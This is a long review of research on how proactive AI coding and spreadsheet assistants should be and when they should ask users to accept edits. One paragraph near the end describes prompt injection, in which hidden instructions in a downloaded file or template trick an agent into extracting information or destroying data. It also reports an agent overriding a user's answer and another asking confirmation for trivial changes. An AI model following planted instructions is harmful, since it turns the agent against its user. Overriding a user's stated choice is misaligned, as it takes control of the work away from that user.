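# How proactive an AI programming assistant should be, and when it should ask the user to accept its actions

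## What proactivity means, and what it means to accept an action

An AI programming assistant uses a large language model to help a person write, explain or repair code. Some assistants only complete the line under the cursor or answer questions in a chat window. Others are agents, which plan several steps and use tools to carry them out, for example by editing files or running commands. Assistants differ in how much they do before the programmer asks for anything and how much they do before the programmer agrees.

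Suppose a programmer is working on a payment form, and the assistant detects a bug in another file. The assistant can stay silent or mention the bug in a short message. It can also show a corrected version and change nothing until the programmer clicks "Accept", or correct the file at once and offer an "Undo" button. Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gave an assistant in a business-management game almost the same four options, called None, Notification, Suggestion and Intervention. Under Intervention, the assistant made the player's decision and the game moved on.

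The "Accept" button is an acceptance control, meaning a button, key or prompt with which the user explicitly allows or refuses an action the assistant proposes. In an agent, this is often an approval prompt, in which the agent asks permission for one specific action, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). An approval prompt is one kind of check-in, which is any moment when an agent stops and asks the user to approve, choose or clarify. The agent can also check in with a question if the code doesn't show whether the function's odd behaviour is deliberate. A checkpoint is a planned point in a multi-step task at which the user verifies the work so far, for example after the fix and before the agent rewrites the tests that depend on it.

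Programmers who don't want to answer every prompt can choose a permission mode, a setting that determines which kinds of action an agent may take without asking. For example, a mode might let the agent edit files without asking, but not delete them. One reason to want such a setting is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. Someone who has already approved forty requests may not read the next one.

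Autonomy is how much of a task an agent may carry out before a person has to approve or decide something. An adaptable system lets the user set its level of automation, while an adaptive one changes the level itself. For example, an adaptive assistant might start applying small fixes without asking after the programmer has accepted ten in a row. A system that chooses for itself whether to act needs a rule. A common one is to act only when the probability that the user wants the action is above an action threshold, the point beyond which acting is expected to be better than not acting. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would correct a function only if it estimated a more than 80 percent chance that the programmer wants the correction. The threshold should be higher when a wrong edit would be harder to repair.

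### Two meanings of "proactive"

Proactivity is how far an assistant goes without being told. This can be confusing, because "without being told" can mean that the user hasn't said help is welcome or that the user hasn't approved a particular change.

Most studies of coding assistants use "proactive" to mean offering help that the programmer didn't request. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, built a chat assistant that sends programmers unrequested suggestions. Each one appears as a one-sentence summary that the programmer can expand, with a "preview" button that highlights what it would change in the code. The coding agent in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) uses activity in the editor to anticipate what the programmer needs and offers suggestions. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a field study with developers, the suggestions are ready-made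 patches that appear in the editor as diffs, which mark the lines a change would add or remove. With all three assistants, the programmer decides which suggestions enter the code.

In *TableTalk*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025) mainly use "proactive" in the other sense. TableTalk is an agent that builds spreadsheets in conversation with a user who has already asked for one. They call it proactive because it edits the sheet without waiting for further approval, whereas the agent they compared it with puts accept and undo buttons in the chat. Participants disagreed about which agent was better. The usage is slightly inconsistent, since the paper also applies the word to how TableTalk moves the conversation along.

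Findings about one meaning therefore do not apply to the other. A programmer who hates unsolicited messages may be happy for an agent to go ahead with an edit she has just requested.

Some authors distinguish proactivity from autonomy. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, use "autonomy" for acting without supervision and "proactivity" for deciding whether and when to act without a prompt. Their agent can notify the developer, ask a question, draft a change or stay silent, but it has no option to apply the change, so their scheme covers only unrequested help. They treat silence as a real option only if the system has found something and withholds it, and they found no description of this behavior in the public documentation of five deployed coding agents. *The New Social Image* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, sorts systems into reactive,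 proactive and autonomous, and uses "autonomous" for those that act without prior confirmation.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) most cleanly separates what sets an agent looking for work (a user's request, an outside event or the agent's own review) from its "intervention depth". An agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for review, or act without further confirmation. The right depth can vary within one project. For example, a developer might let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing changes to the application. In a scenario-based study with 30 participants, trust fell sharply after the agent chose the wrong depth once, even though its work was correct, and returning to the right depth did not necessarily restore trust. The study is thin evidence about daily programming, but it suggests that people care about an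 agent's intervention depth as well as what it produces.

### Accepting, stopping and undoing

Liang and colleagues describe accept and undo buttons as "direct manipulation" interfaces. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term in 1982 for interfaces in which the user acts on visible objects with quick, reversible steps and sees the result at once. For example, the user moves a file by dragging it into a folder rather than typing a command that contains the file's path.

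In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997), Shneiderman lists three principles of direct manipulation. The objects and actions of interest stay visible. The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons instead of typing complex syntax. Every operation is rapid, incremental and reversible, and its effect is visible immediately (the systems he demonstrated that year updated the screen within a tenth of a second). Users can then see whether a step brings them closer to their goal and undo it if it doesn't, which he thought made them less anxious and more confident.

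An agent that edits six files at once is hard to reconcile with these principles, because the step is large and most of its effect is outside the open window. Controls for accepting, stopping and undoing the agent's actions give the user back some control, but they apply at different moments and have different drawbacks.

The user accepts an action before the system takes it. Each time, even when the proposal is right, she has to stop her work, read the proposal, judge it and click. If she has just requested the action, her click gives the system almost no new information. Shneiderman distrusted software that makes surprising changes, yet he conceded that consulting users beforehand could still "disrupt problem-solving processes and annoy users". But asking first gives the user a chance to prevent damage that nobody could repair later.

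A user can stop an action while it is running. A stop button doesn't require the user to answer anything, but it only helps if they are watching, and using it can leave work half finished. An edit that takes half a second is over before the user can stop it.

Undoing happens after an action has run, and is only needed if the action was wrong. The user then has to notice the mistake, work out what changed and reverse it, possibly after building more code on top. Some actions cannot be undone. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code that the developer reviews. They therefore treat code review and action approval as separate tasks.

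Consistent with these differences, *TableTalk* recommends that designers always provide controls for stopping and undoing, and that they let programmers turn off the accept step. Liang and colleagues left to future work how a system could determine automatically when to offer an accept control.

### The Shneiderman–Maes debate

The choice of buttons reflects an older disagreement over whether software should take initiative for its user at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) records Shneiderman and Maes's debate on this question at two conferences. Pattie Maes led the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory.

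Shneiderman argued that people who understand the display can predict what the system will do, that this makes them feel in control, and that only then will they take responsibility for the result. He feared that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents would let both programmers and operators avoid responsibility for failures. He also doubted that software could infer what people want. One of his demonstrations plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. Odd lines on the plot looked like a programming error but turned out to be drug arrests that one county had made on a single day. He argued that an agent's designer could hardly have anticipated this pattern, which a person can see in a tenth of a second.

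His 1997 paper also argues that even occasional unexpected behaviour makes users pause to see what has happened, and that they may be unable to predict the next change or restore the earlier state. Instead of software that adapts itself, he proposed larger control panels on which people set the behaviour they want, as they set cruise control in a car. In current terms, he preferred adaptable systems to adaptive ones. A coding agent's permission modes closely resemble his control panels.

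Maes replied that this style no longer suited computing. Twenty years earlier, users had put every file on their machines in its place, and nothing changed unless they changed it. By 1997, users were working with a vast, unstructured and constantly changing network, and they had less training and more to keep track of. She argued that people delegate when they are overloaded. She added that people don't want to do some jobs, however good the tools are. For example, she would not fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

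Her examples cover both meanings of "proactive". Letizia, a browsing agent from her laboratory, looked ahead through the links on a page and pointed out ones that might interest the reader, which is unrequested help. Kasbah bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and hold firm until the end of a two-month period, after which it negotiated without coming back for approval. The student gave consent once, in the form of limits. (Maes's earlier agents also let users set thresholds for when the software would suggest something and when it would act.)

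Maes observed that she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they had different tasks in mind. He worked with trained professionals and well-organised data, and she worked with casual users of the web. When someone in the audience raised medical systems and cockpits, she answered that she had concentrated on applications where mistakes do little harm, because she thought it very hard to build agents that are always right. Programming falls between the two. Its users are trained and its material is highly structured, which supports Shneiderman's position, but a large codebase contains more than one person can inspect by hand, which is Maes's argument. Errors range in severity from a misnamed variable to a deleted database.

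Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than their debate's billing suggested. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, and that users must be able to understand, control and bypass them. Shneiderman said her closing slide on understanding and control might have been his own. He also accepted adaptive algorithms "below the table", like those that regulate a car engine, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) recounts that Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who later designed systems combining the two approaches, called the opposition between them a "false dichotomy".

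The question has returned with language-model agents, and people can now often choose between both options in one window. Dizon (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, built a content management system in which participants could do a task themselves by clicking through it or give it to an assistant. Across sixteen scenarios, differences between individuals accounted for about half the variance in how much they used the assistant. The type of operation made no significant difference, and participants did not systematically keep the riskier operations for themselves. If that holds more widely, neither Shneiderman's user nor Maes's is typical.

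### Five roles for the user

Users have many options between steering every step and handing over the whole job. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five of them after the user's role. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
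|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand; may suggest actions but does not take them unbidden | Plans and directs all the work |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and execution with the user | Edits the plan and the agent's work; takes over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback, requests changes, pauses the agent |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or refuses, supplies passwords, lists in advance what needs approval |
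| Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads the activity log; can use an emergency off-switch |

The scale measures how much an agent does without the user's acceptance, not how much unrequested help it offers. An agent at the operator level may offer any number of unrequested suggestions if it carries out none of them without approval, while the agent in the observer example starts work only because a user has submitted a request. Feng and colleagues also warn that a disengaged approver may approve actions without thinking, which is the danger in approval fatigue.

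The roles have caught on among researchers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, uses them to grade the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. They work less well in survey questions for programmers. Wu and colleagues used them in the first draft of their developer survey and tested it in a small pilot, with three people thinking aloud as they answered. Participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, probably in part because a developer can hold several roles within an hour, rewriting the agent's plan as a collaborator and then approving its shell commands one by one. Wu and colleagues replaced the roles with a five-point scale from close human supervision to independent agent work.

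## TableTalk: a spreadsheet agent that acts, compared with one that asks

Many people program in spreadsheets without thinking of it as programming. Liang and colleagues call them spreadsheet programmers and include administrators, retail managers, teachers and analysts. Their example is Alma, who wants to see where her business spends its money. She fills a table with the date, cost and category of each transaction from receipts and bank statements. To find last month's biggest categories, she would have to filter the rows by date, group them by category, add up the costs, save the totals in a second table and sort it. Alma doesn't see that the problem breaks down into these steps, finds the formulas hard to write, and eventually gives up.

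Liang and colleagues built TableTalk to help with both difficulties. They first analysed 62 Excel templates and ran a study with seven spreadsheet programmers. They concluded that a tool should guide the user through the job (they call this scaffolding), adapt to the user's case and build the sheet in small increments. Fixed templates and written instructions are often too general or too specific, and they reasoned that a language model could provide the missing flexibility.

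### How the two agents work

The user types a request into a chat, and TableTalk reads the workbook, then plans what to do. The plan follows a sequence that Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card found when they studied how professionals turn data into something useful. These professionals gather information, work out a schema (for a spreadsheet, which columns the table needs), manipulate the data to get insights, and produce a result that somebody can act on. The user takes part in the planning and can comment on the columns TableTalk proposes.

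Next, TableTalk runs its tools, each of which adds one small feature, such as a formula, directly to the workbook. It then reports in the chat what it has done and offers three possible next steps, and the user can pick one to steer the plan. In Alma's case, it might build the table of transactions first and then offer to total the costs by category, add a chart or restrict the figures to the past month.

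The study compared TableTalk with Copilot, Microsoft's built-in assistant for Excel, which had accept and undo buttons in its chat.

TableTalk lacks those buttons and doesn't ask the user to approve its edits. Instead, it stops after every increment and waits for the user to choose among three directions for what to do next. Liang and colleagues designed it this way partly in reaction to earlier agents, which mostly limited the user to an initial request. One of these was SheetCopilot, a 2023 agent that completed 44.3 percent of 221 spreadsheet tasks in a single attempt, without user correction along the way.

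### What the study found

Twenty spreadsheet programmers each used both agents, one for each of two 15-minute tasks. This within-subject design suits spreadsheet studies because people's skill with Excel varies widely, and the design compares each participant with themselves.

Most of the results favoured TableTalk. Other spreadsheet programmers judged the finished sheets and preferred TableTalk's to the baseline's in 42 of 60 comparisons. Participants rated the mental demand at 4.3 out of 10 with TableTalk and 5.9 with the baseline. With TableTalk, they also spent 112 fewer seconds thinking about which spreadsheet operations to perform, a reduction equal to 12.6 percent of the task time.

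Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred TableTalk overall. This is a modest majority for so few people. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The number rose to 16 when participants were asked to assume that both agents responded equally fast, so TableTalk probably lost some support because it was slower. The 60 comparisons are also weaker evidence than 60 separate tests would be. Twenty people using two agents produce at most 40 sheets, so the average sheet must have appeared in at least three comparisons.

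TableTalk ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so its response times and mistakes reflect the technology of that year. Liang and colleagues published the final version of the paper in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* in December 2025. What people said about being asked for permission is probably less dated than the response times and mistakes.

### The disagreement over the accept button

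Liang and colleagues cite six participants as valuing TableTalk's direct edits and seven as preferring the baseline's controls. P15 is in both groups, so at most twelve participants are cited on acceptance and at least eight are not. The figures therefore count interview remarks, not the preferences of all participants.

The people who liked direct edits objected to confirming something they had just requested. Someone who types "sort this table by cost" has already agreed to the sorting.

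Those who preferred the buttons felt that the spreadsheet was theirs and that they should approve any changes to it. They also worried that the agent would do more than they had in mind. An accept step lets the user catch an extra column or a reformatted heading before it reaches the sheet.

The two complaints are compatible, because they fit different requests. "Sort this table by cost" leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. "Make me an expense tracker" leaves it the columns, the layout, the formulas and the treatment of refunds, and the user has consented to none of these in particular. A confirmation after the first request repeats what the user said, while a confirmation after the second may be the first time she sees what the agent took her to mean. The same person could reasonably want the button for one and not the other, which may be why P15 turns up twice. (This is an interpretation.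 The study did not vary how much the requests left open.)

The missing buttons also seem to have affected participants' overall preference less than the seven complaints would suggest. Only three participants gave them as a reason for preferring the baseline. The others who liked the controls either preferred TableTalk anyway or chose for other reasons.

### Why the study can't settle the question

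The study did not isolate the effect of the accept button. TableTalk also guided its users through a plan, suggested what to do next, took longer to respond and produced better sheets, and any of these could have affected the ratings. Mental demand might have been lower because users had no proposals to approve, or just as plausibly because they could choose from three next steps when they didn't know how to continue. A cleaner test would compare the same agent with and without the accept step.

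The evidence that people's wishes depend on expertise and on the task is even weaker. The evidence for expertise is mainly a remark by P15 about people who have used Excel for a long time, and the evidence for task context is a remark by P6 about a business table whose form is already settled. Both ideas are plausible. An unexpected change to a settled table can do more harm than one in a blank sheet, because colleagues and other formulas may depend on the table. But two remarks can only suggest what to look for, and Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers is a much better source on both points.

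Participants overlooked mistakes in formulas with both agents, including the one that gave them an accept button. People usually argue for an accept step because it makes the user look at a change before it goes in, but here participants could press the button without finding the mistake.

In a spreadsheet, it is easy to accept an agent's changes without checking them. The grid displays values rather than formulas, and a wrong formula can produce a believable number. If the agent fills 500 cells, the user would have to click into them to see how it calculated the values, and few people will. An accept button makes the user decide whether to keep the change but doesn't help them judge whether it is correct.

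### PISTA: pausing after each step

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, came closer to a controlled test. Their agent, PISTA, is an Excel add-in that pauses after each step of a task, shows the formula it used and the cells it affected, and explains what it did and why. The user can ask a question, correct the step in a few words or click forward. PISTA differs from both agents in the TableTalk study. Like TableTalk, it edits without prior approval, but it then waits for the user to let it continue.

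The hard part was deciding how often the agent should pause. In a first study, eight people used a simpler version to work out a restocking order for a food warehouse. They liked following the agent step by step, but a long series of tiny steps disrupted their work, and steps that combined too much were hard to check. Sabouri and colleagues settled on having PISTA pause when it changes data or the logic of a calculation, and when it makes a decision that affects later steps, such as building a pivot table instead of summarising the data with formulas. Everything else it does goes into the same step.

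All eight found it useful to correct a single step, but five hesitated to do so because they couldn't tell how a correction would affect later steps. One complained that there was no way to revert a step. In the finished version, a correction that affects later steps starts a new branch and keeps the old one, so the user can switch between them and compare the results. Branching was the most popular feature in the main study, where 15 of the 16 participants used it. Ten used the explanations, and six used the display of formulas and cell ranges.

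An undo facility therefore lets people repair damage and can also make them willing to intervene. It also lowers the action threshold by making mistakes less harmful.

In the main study, 16 people each did one financial task with PISTA and another with the same agent without its special features. That version edited the workbook directly and wrote a summary at the end. The underlying agent was equally capable in both conditions, which removes the biggest weakness of the TableTalk comparison. Each task had five requirements, and a financial analyst had confirmed that the two tasks were equally difficult.

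Participants met about the same share of the requirements with PISTA (53 percent) as with the plain agent (50 percent), but they understood the result better with PISTA. When the researchers asked them to explain what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points after using PISTA and 2.94 after using the plain agent. They also felt more in control with PISTA, and 12 of the 16 said it gave them a stronger sense of owning the spreadsheet. This finding is directly relevant to the complaint about ownership in the TableTalk study, and it suggests that a person can feel the work is theirs without approving each edit in advance.

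Corrections were also shorter in PISTA, averaging 13 words for a single step, compared with 28 for a prompt to the plain agent, where people had to restate the context. Several people had been reluctant to correct the plain agent at all because they feared it would redo everything and break the sheet.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work are not enough. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the plain agent offered almost nothing to review except a summary. A fair comparison would use an agent that works straight through and then presents the same formulas, explanations and branches at the end. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the pauses helped or whether the explanations alone would have been enough.

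The case that PISTA helps people catch errors is also weaker than it looks. Participants identified 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the plain agent, a small difference, and the count includes problems that the tool itself pointed out. Some participants described mistakes they would otherwise have missed, but P9 said that trusting PISTA more meant not feeling "the need to be as thorough" in checking. Sabouri and colleagues treat this growing trust as a benefit. But participants left nearly half the requirements unmet with either agent, so the trust could just as well be a sign that watching an agent work makes its output seem more reliable than it is.

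Users' stated preferences are also an uncertain guide to what helps them. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on interfaces that force people to think before they accept an AI's answer. These interfaces reduced overreliance, but people preferred the less demanding ones, even though they did worse with them. The TableTalk participants who disliked the accept step may be in the same position. Their irritation matters, but it doesn't show that the step was useless to them. But given the missed formula errors, there is little reason to think that it protected them much.

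Neither spreadsheet study gives much evidence about long or unfamiliar jobs. Sabouri and colleagues' 16 participants were 21 to 31 years old, 12 of them were graduate students, and each task was meant to take no more than 15 minutes. Someone who pauses ten times in 15 minutes may still read every explanation, but over a full working day, approval fatigue could set in with PISTA's forward button as it does with an accept button.

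### What Liang and colleagues recommend

Liang and colleagues recommend making the agent's proactivity adjustable, because people disagreed about how proactive they wanted it to be. They also recommend stop and undo controls that are always available, and an accept step that users can switch off.

The study didn't test treating the accept step differently, but doing so makes sense because that step is the only control that interrupts users when the agent is right.

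These recommendations are for an adaptable system, in which users choose the setting themselves, and they may be badly placed to do so. Someone new to an agent doesn't yet know how often it goes wrong. Someone who turns the accept step off for an afternoon of small formatting changes may forget to turn it back on before editing the table her whole department uses. A single switch also applies the same setting to "sort this table by cost" and "make me an expense tracker", two very different requests that the same person may type.

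Liang and colleagues left open how a system could decide automatically when to offer an accept control. The system would have to estimate how likely the user is to want a particular edit, how much harm a wrong one would do and how easily she could reverse it, then weigh these against the interruption. The TableTalk study measured none of these quantities. PISTA's two hand-written triggers partly address the problem, but they depend only on what the agent is doing, so a novice and an accountant get the same pauses.

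### What spreadsheet assistants do now

Excel's Copilot has since moved from asking to acting. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, it now opens in an edit mode that changes the workbook directly, as TableTalk did. The user can switch to a plan mode, in which Copilot presents a plan for confirmation before it starts, or to a chat-only mode that changes nothing. A stop button sits next to the chat field. This design is close to what Liang and colleagues recommended, except that the accept step is off by default and, when turned on, applies to the plan as a whole.

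Users can also undo Copilot's changes or go back to an earlier version of the file. However, Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* warns that once the user saves the changes, everyone with access to the workbook can see them, including people who are editing it at the same time. If a colleague has already made a decision based on a wrong total, undoing the change won't reverse that decision.

OpenAI chose the opposite default. ChatGPT for Excel asks for permission before it changes a workbook, and users can undo its edits afterwards. Two large companies therefore disagree about whether an agent in Excel should ask users to accept its changes, as the 20 participants did.

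Claude for Excel falls between these two approaches. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, it warns the user before overwriting existing data and asks for confirmation when it proposes a risky operation. Like PISTA's rule, this one depends on the action rather than the person, but it is based on possible harm instead of changes to the calculation. It would therefore let Claude enter a subtly wrong formula in an empty column without asking.

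Anthropic gives a reason for these confirmations that did not come up in the TableTalk study. A downloaded template or a supplier's file can contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into extracting information, altering records or destroying data. The confirmation then protects the user from whoever wrote the file, because she can refuse an action she never requested.

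## Two laboratory experiments with coding assistants that speak first

TableTalk and PISTA start work only after the user asks for something, but in two experiments that appeared at the same conference in April 2025, coding assistants offered help without being asked. Chen and colleagues varied how insistently the assistant offered help. Kevin Pu and colleagues, in *Assistance or Disruption?*, tried six triggers for offering help and gave the agent a visible cursor so that programmers could see what it was doing.

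### How Chen and colleagues' assistant picks its moment

The assistant sits in a chat panel next to the code editor. It can read the programmer's code, her earlier chat messages and the errors that appear when she runs the code. It runs on GPT-4o, the 2024 model that TableTalk also used.

Earlier research had found that people use coding assistants either to write what they already have in mind faster or to work out what to do next. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid interrupting someone who knows what she is writing, so their assistant stays quiet while the programmer is typing, chatting or looking at an earlier suggestion. It may offer something new after she has been idle for five seconds, if at least 20 seconds have passed since the last suggestion or chat message. If she starts coding again before GPT-4o has answered, it doesn't show the suggestions. But when she runs her code and it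 fails, the assistant offers help at once, because she has already stopped coding.

The five and 20 seconds are rough estimates from pilot sessions with four people.

Suggestions arrive three at a time. Each one-sentence summary begins with the type of suggestion, such as a bug fix or a new feature, and expands into code and a few bullet points. The programmer can copy the code and paste it in herself. If she presses "preview" instead, GPT-4o writes a new version of her file with the suggestion built in, and she can keep all the changes, some of them or none. (A separate button labelled "Accept" only adds the suggestion to the chat, so that she can ask follow-up questions. It changes nothing in the code.)

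### More tests passed, but one unpopular version

Chen and colleagues recruited 65 students in the United States, mostly graduate students. Each spent 20 minutes coding in Python with a plain chat assistant and 20 minutes with only one of three proactive versions, in random order. The tasks were to extend the code of an online shop or a to-do list, or to analyse sales or weather data with NumPy, a package for numerical work.

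The Suggest and Preview version had all the features described above, and the Suggest version lacked only the preview button. Chen and colleagues removed both the preview button and the guiding prompts from the Persistent Suggest version. It waited five seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and showed five suggestions instead of three.

| Version | Increase in tests passed over plain chat | Participants who preferred it to plain chat |
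|---|---|---|
| Suggest and Preview | 12.1% (±5.1) | 80% |
| Suggest | 18% (±5.8) | 90% |
| Persistent Suggest | 11.6% (±5.0) | 47% |

All three increases are statistically significant. The differences between them are small compared with the margins of error, so the table is not evidence that the preview button did harm. The preferences differ much more clearly, and Persistent Suggest was significantly less popular than either of the others.

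Participants passed more tests with Persistent Suggest than with plain chat, but they did not like it and called it "distracting" and "annoying". A plausible explanation is that tests only measure whether the final code works, so one suggestion that catches a bug can make up for many useless ones, but the programmer still has to deal with the useless ones. The usage logs fit this explanation. With Persistent Suggest, participants expanded an average of 9.5 suggestions per task and copied code 2.1 times, or about one copy for every five suggestions expanded. With Suggest, they expanded 6.4 and copied code 3.1 times, or about one copy for every two. None of these differences in usage was statistically significant, so the explanation remains unproven.

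It's also unclear how much of the dislike was due to frequency. Five suggestions take longer to look through than three, and the suggestions may have been worse without the guiding prompts. Chen and colleagues changed the frequency, the number of suggestions and the prompts all at once, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

A bigger problem with the comparison to plain chat is that only the proactive assistants could see the programmer's code. One participant called the plain chat "pretty useless" for this reason. Some or all of the improvement in tests may come from access to the code rather than from unrequested help. A fairer baseline would be an assistant that can read the code but waits for a question.

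Chen and colleagues also found that the benefit of the proactive versions did not differ significantly by Python expertise or experience with AI tools, though only about six participants were beginners. Women gained significantly more than men, but there were only about 22 women and this was one of several comparisons, so the result should be replicated before designers rely on it.

Several participants wanted to be able to turn the suggestions on and off or set how often they came, and one wanted a place to describe the task. The kind of suggestion also mattered. Of the 69 suggestions participants added to their chat, 18 were ideas for new functionality and 18 pointed out hidden bugs, while only one explained existing code. Five of the six suggestions participants deleted were about making code more efficient or modular, which the tests didn't reward.

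### CodingGenie: choosing what kind of help appears

In *CodingGenie*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a similar assistant into the Visual Studio Code editor and added two controls. Users can write a task description, which is included in every request to the model. A developer might paste in the ticket she is working on. Users can also choose which of six kinds of suggestion appear: improvements, explanations, new ideas, tests, bug fixes and syntax hints. Built-in timers, rather than either control, set how often suggestions appear, though users can also request them manually.

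To demonstrate the controls, Zhao and colleagues generated three suggestions under each setting in three example situations. In one, a developer had a ticket about making a benchmark run faster. Adding the task description raised the number of relevant suggestions from zero to three. In another, a student wanted help that would teach rather than finish the assignment. Choosing the kinds of suggestion raised the number of relevant ones from one to three, while the task description made no difference. In the third, a hobby project, all the suggestions were relevant from the start.

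Zhao and colleagues judged a handful of their own tool's suggestions, so this is a demonstration rather than a user study. The result with the ticket is still easy to believe, because CodingGenie reads only 500 characters of code on either side of the cursor, and that code may not show that the developer cares about speed.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated what proactivity costs in money. They start from a simple formula:

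total cost = number of requests × cost per request

Zhao and colleagues estimated that, at January 2025 prices, a proactive request to GPT-4o cost roughly ten times as much as a request to a small autocomplete model. If both kinds of request are equally frequent, the total cost is 1 + 10 = 11 times that of autocomplete alone. If proactive requests are one tenth as frequent, it is 1 + (0.1 × 10) = 2 times. Zhao and colleagues expected the lower figure. GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, then cost $10 a month, so they gave $20 as an upper bound. That figure depends on the one-in-ten assumption, which they admit needs further study, so it isn't really an upper bound. Still, by this calculation, an assistant that makes proactive requests more often costs its provider more, as well as taking up more of the user's attention.

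### Codellaborator: six triggers and a visible cursor

Pu and colleagues' agent, Codellaborator, acts as a partner in pair programming, where two people work on the same code. It runs on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, a model generation older than the one Chen and colleagues' assistant uses. It helps mostly through messages, but it can also write in the file without prior approval, for example to document a function the programmer has just finished. This makes Codellaborator proactive in both senses, so it is harder to tell whether people objected to the unrequested help or to the unapproved edits.

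Six events in the editor can trigger the assistant. Pu and colleagues chose these events based on research on interruptions, which suggests that people mind an interruption less when their mental workload is low or they have just finished part of a task.

| Trigger | Why it might be a good moment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No activity for 30 seconds | Low workload, or the programmer is stuck | Participants said they were often thinking hard |
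| Finishing a block of code | End of a subtask | Fired 107 times; participants ignored about half |
| Running the program | End of a subtask | Fired 102 times; 66.7% led to engagement |
| Pasting several lines | End of a subtask | 73.1% led to engagement |
| Starting a new line after a comment | The comment may be a request | Fired 78 times; 69.2% led to engagement, but some comments were only notes |
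| Keeping code selected for 15 seconds | The selection may be a request | Some participants select code just to focus on it |

After a trigger, GPT-4 receives the code and the cursor position and picks an action from a short list, which usually includes doing nothing. If the programmer ignores an offer that followed inactivity or a selection, the agent waits longer before making another. It also cancels its pending actions when the programmer starts writing it a message.

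The agent has three presence cues. Its own cursor moves to the relevant lines, selects the old code and types the replacement as a person would. A bubble next to the cursor shows a status such as "Thinking...", and a purple highlight marks new code for five seconds. Programmers can also start a "breakout", Pu and colleagues' term for a conversation attached to a particular line of code.

Eighteen computer science students each used three versions of the system, spending up to 30 minutes on one small Python project with each version. PromptOnly responded only to chat messages and code comments. CodeGhost was proactive but had no presence cues or breakouts, and the full Codellaborator added both.

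### Quicker to read, no quicker to finish

Participants took an average of 34.5 seconds to interpret a response from PromptOnly, compared with 19.8 seconds for CodeGhost and 18.7 for Codellaborator. Pu and colleagues describe this as a gain in efficiency and suggest that the proactive help arrived when it fitted what the programmer was doing. The averages may also be lower because the proactive agents sent many messages that merely acknowledged finished code, and these take little time to read.

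Tasks took just under 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between the versions. PromptOnly was a stronger baseline than Chen and colleagues' plain chat, because it used the same model and basic instructions as the proactive versions and participants rated all three as similarly aware of the user's actions. This makes it more likely that access to the code explains part of the improvement in Chen and colleagues' tests. But participants passed every test in 50 of the 54 sessions, so the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference in code quality.

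After each task, participants rated statements about their experience from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Average rating | PromptOnly | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant was disruptive | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| I was aware of what it was doing | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| It felt like a tool rather than a partner | 5.67 | 4.17 | 3.61 |

Both proactive versions were significantly more disruptive than PromptOnly. Pu and colleagues also conclude that the presence cues and breakouts reduced disruption and made people more aware of the agent's actions. The averages are consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. If the additions had no effect on disruption, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight (p = 0.131). The difference in awareness between CodeGhost and Codellaborator wasn't significant either. In the interviews, eight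 participants said that the agent's presence helped them follow it, a few found it distracting, and two thought it took up too much of the screen. The experiment also can't show whether any benefit came from the cursor or the breakouts.

The evidence on control and code understanding comes mostly from interviews. Four participants felt they could still steer the work, while six worried about relying on the agent too much and losing control. P10 described "fighting against the AI" over the plan for the code. People were similarly divided over TableTalk's direct edits.

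Half of the participants came to rely on the agent to write the code while they reviewed it. P3 noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written", and others worried that they would struggle to maintain code they hadn't thought through. These worries are reasonable, but Pu and colleagues didn't test anyone's understanding. Sabouri and colleagues did better by asking PISTA's users to explain what the agent had done. P14 independently found a remedy, which was to give the agent one small instruction at a time and check each result.

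Pu and colleagues had also told the agent to make clear whether it was acting or waiting for approval. Participants liked having a chance to stop it, but it sometimes asked them to confirm things as minor as a new variable name. Asking is also only useful if the agent acts on the answer. When it asked one participant, P9, who should write an import statement, P9 offered to do it, but the agent wrote the statement itself.

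### Should proactivity depend on the stage of the work?

Pu and colleagues propose that an assistant should be more or less proactive depending on what the programmer is doing. Their participants generally welcomed help with planning, debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). They wanted to be left alone while writing code they had already planned.

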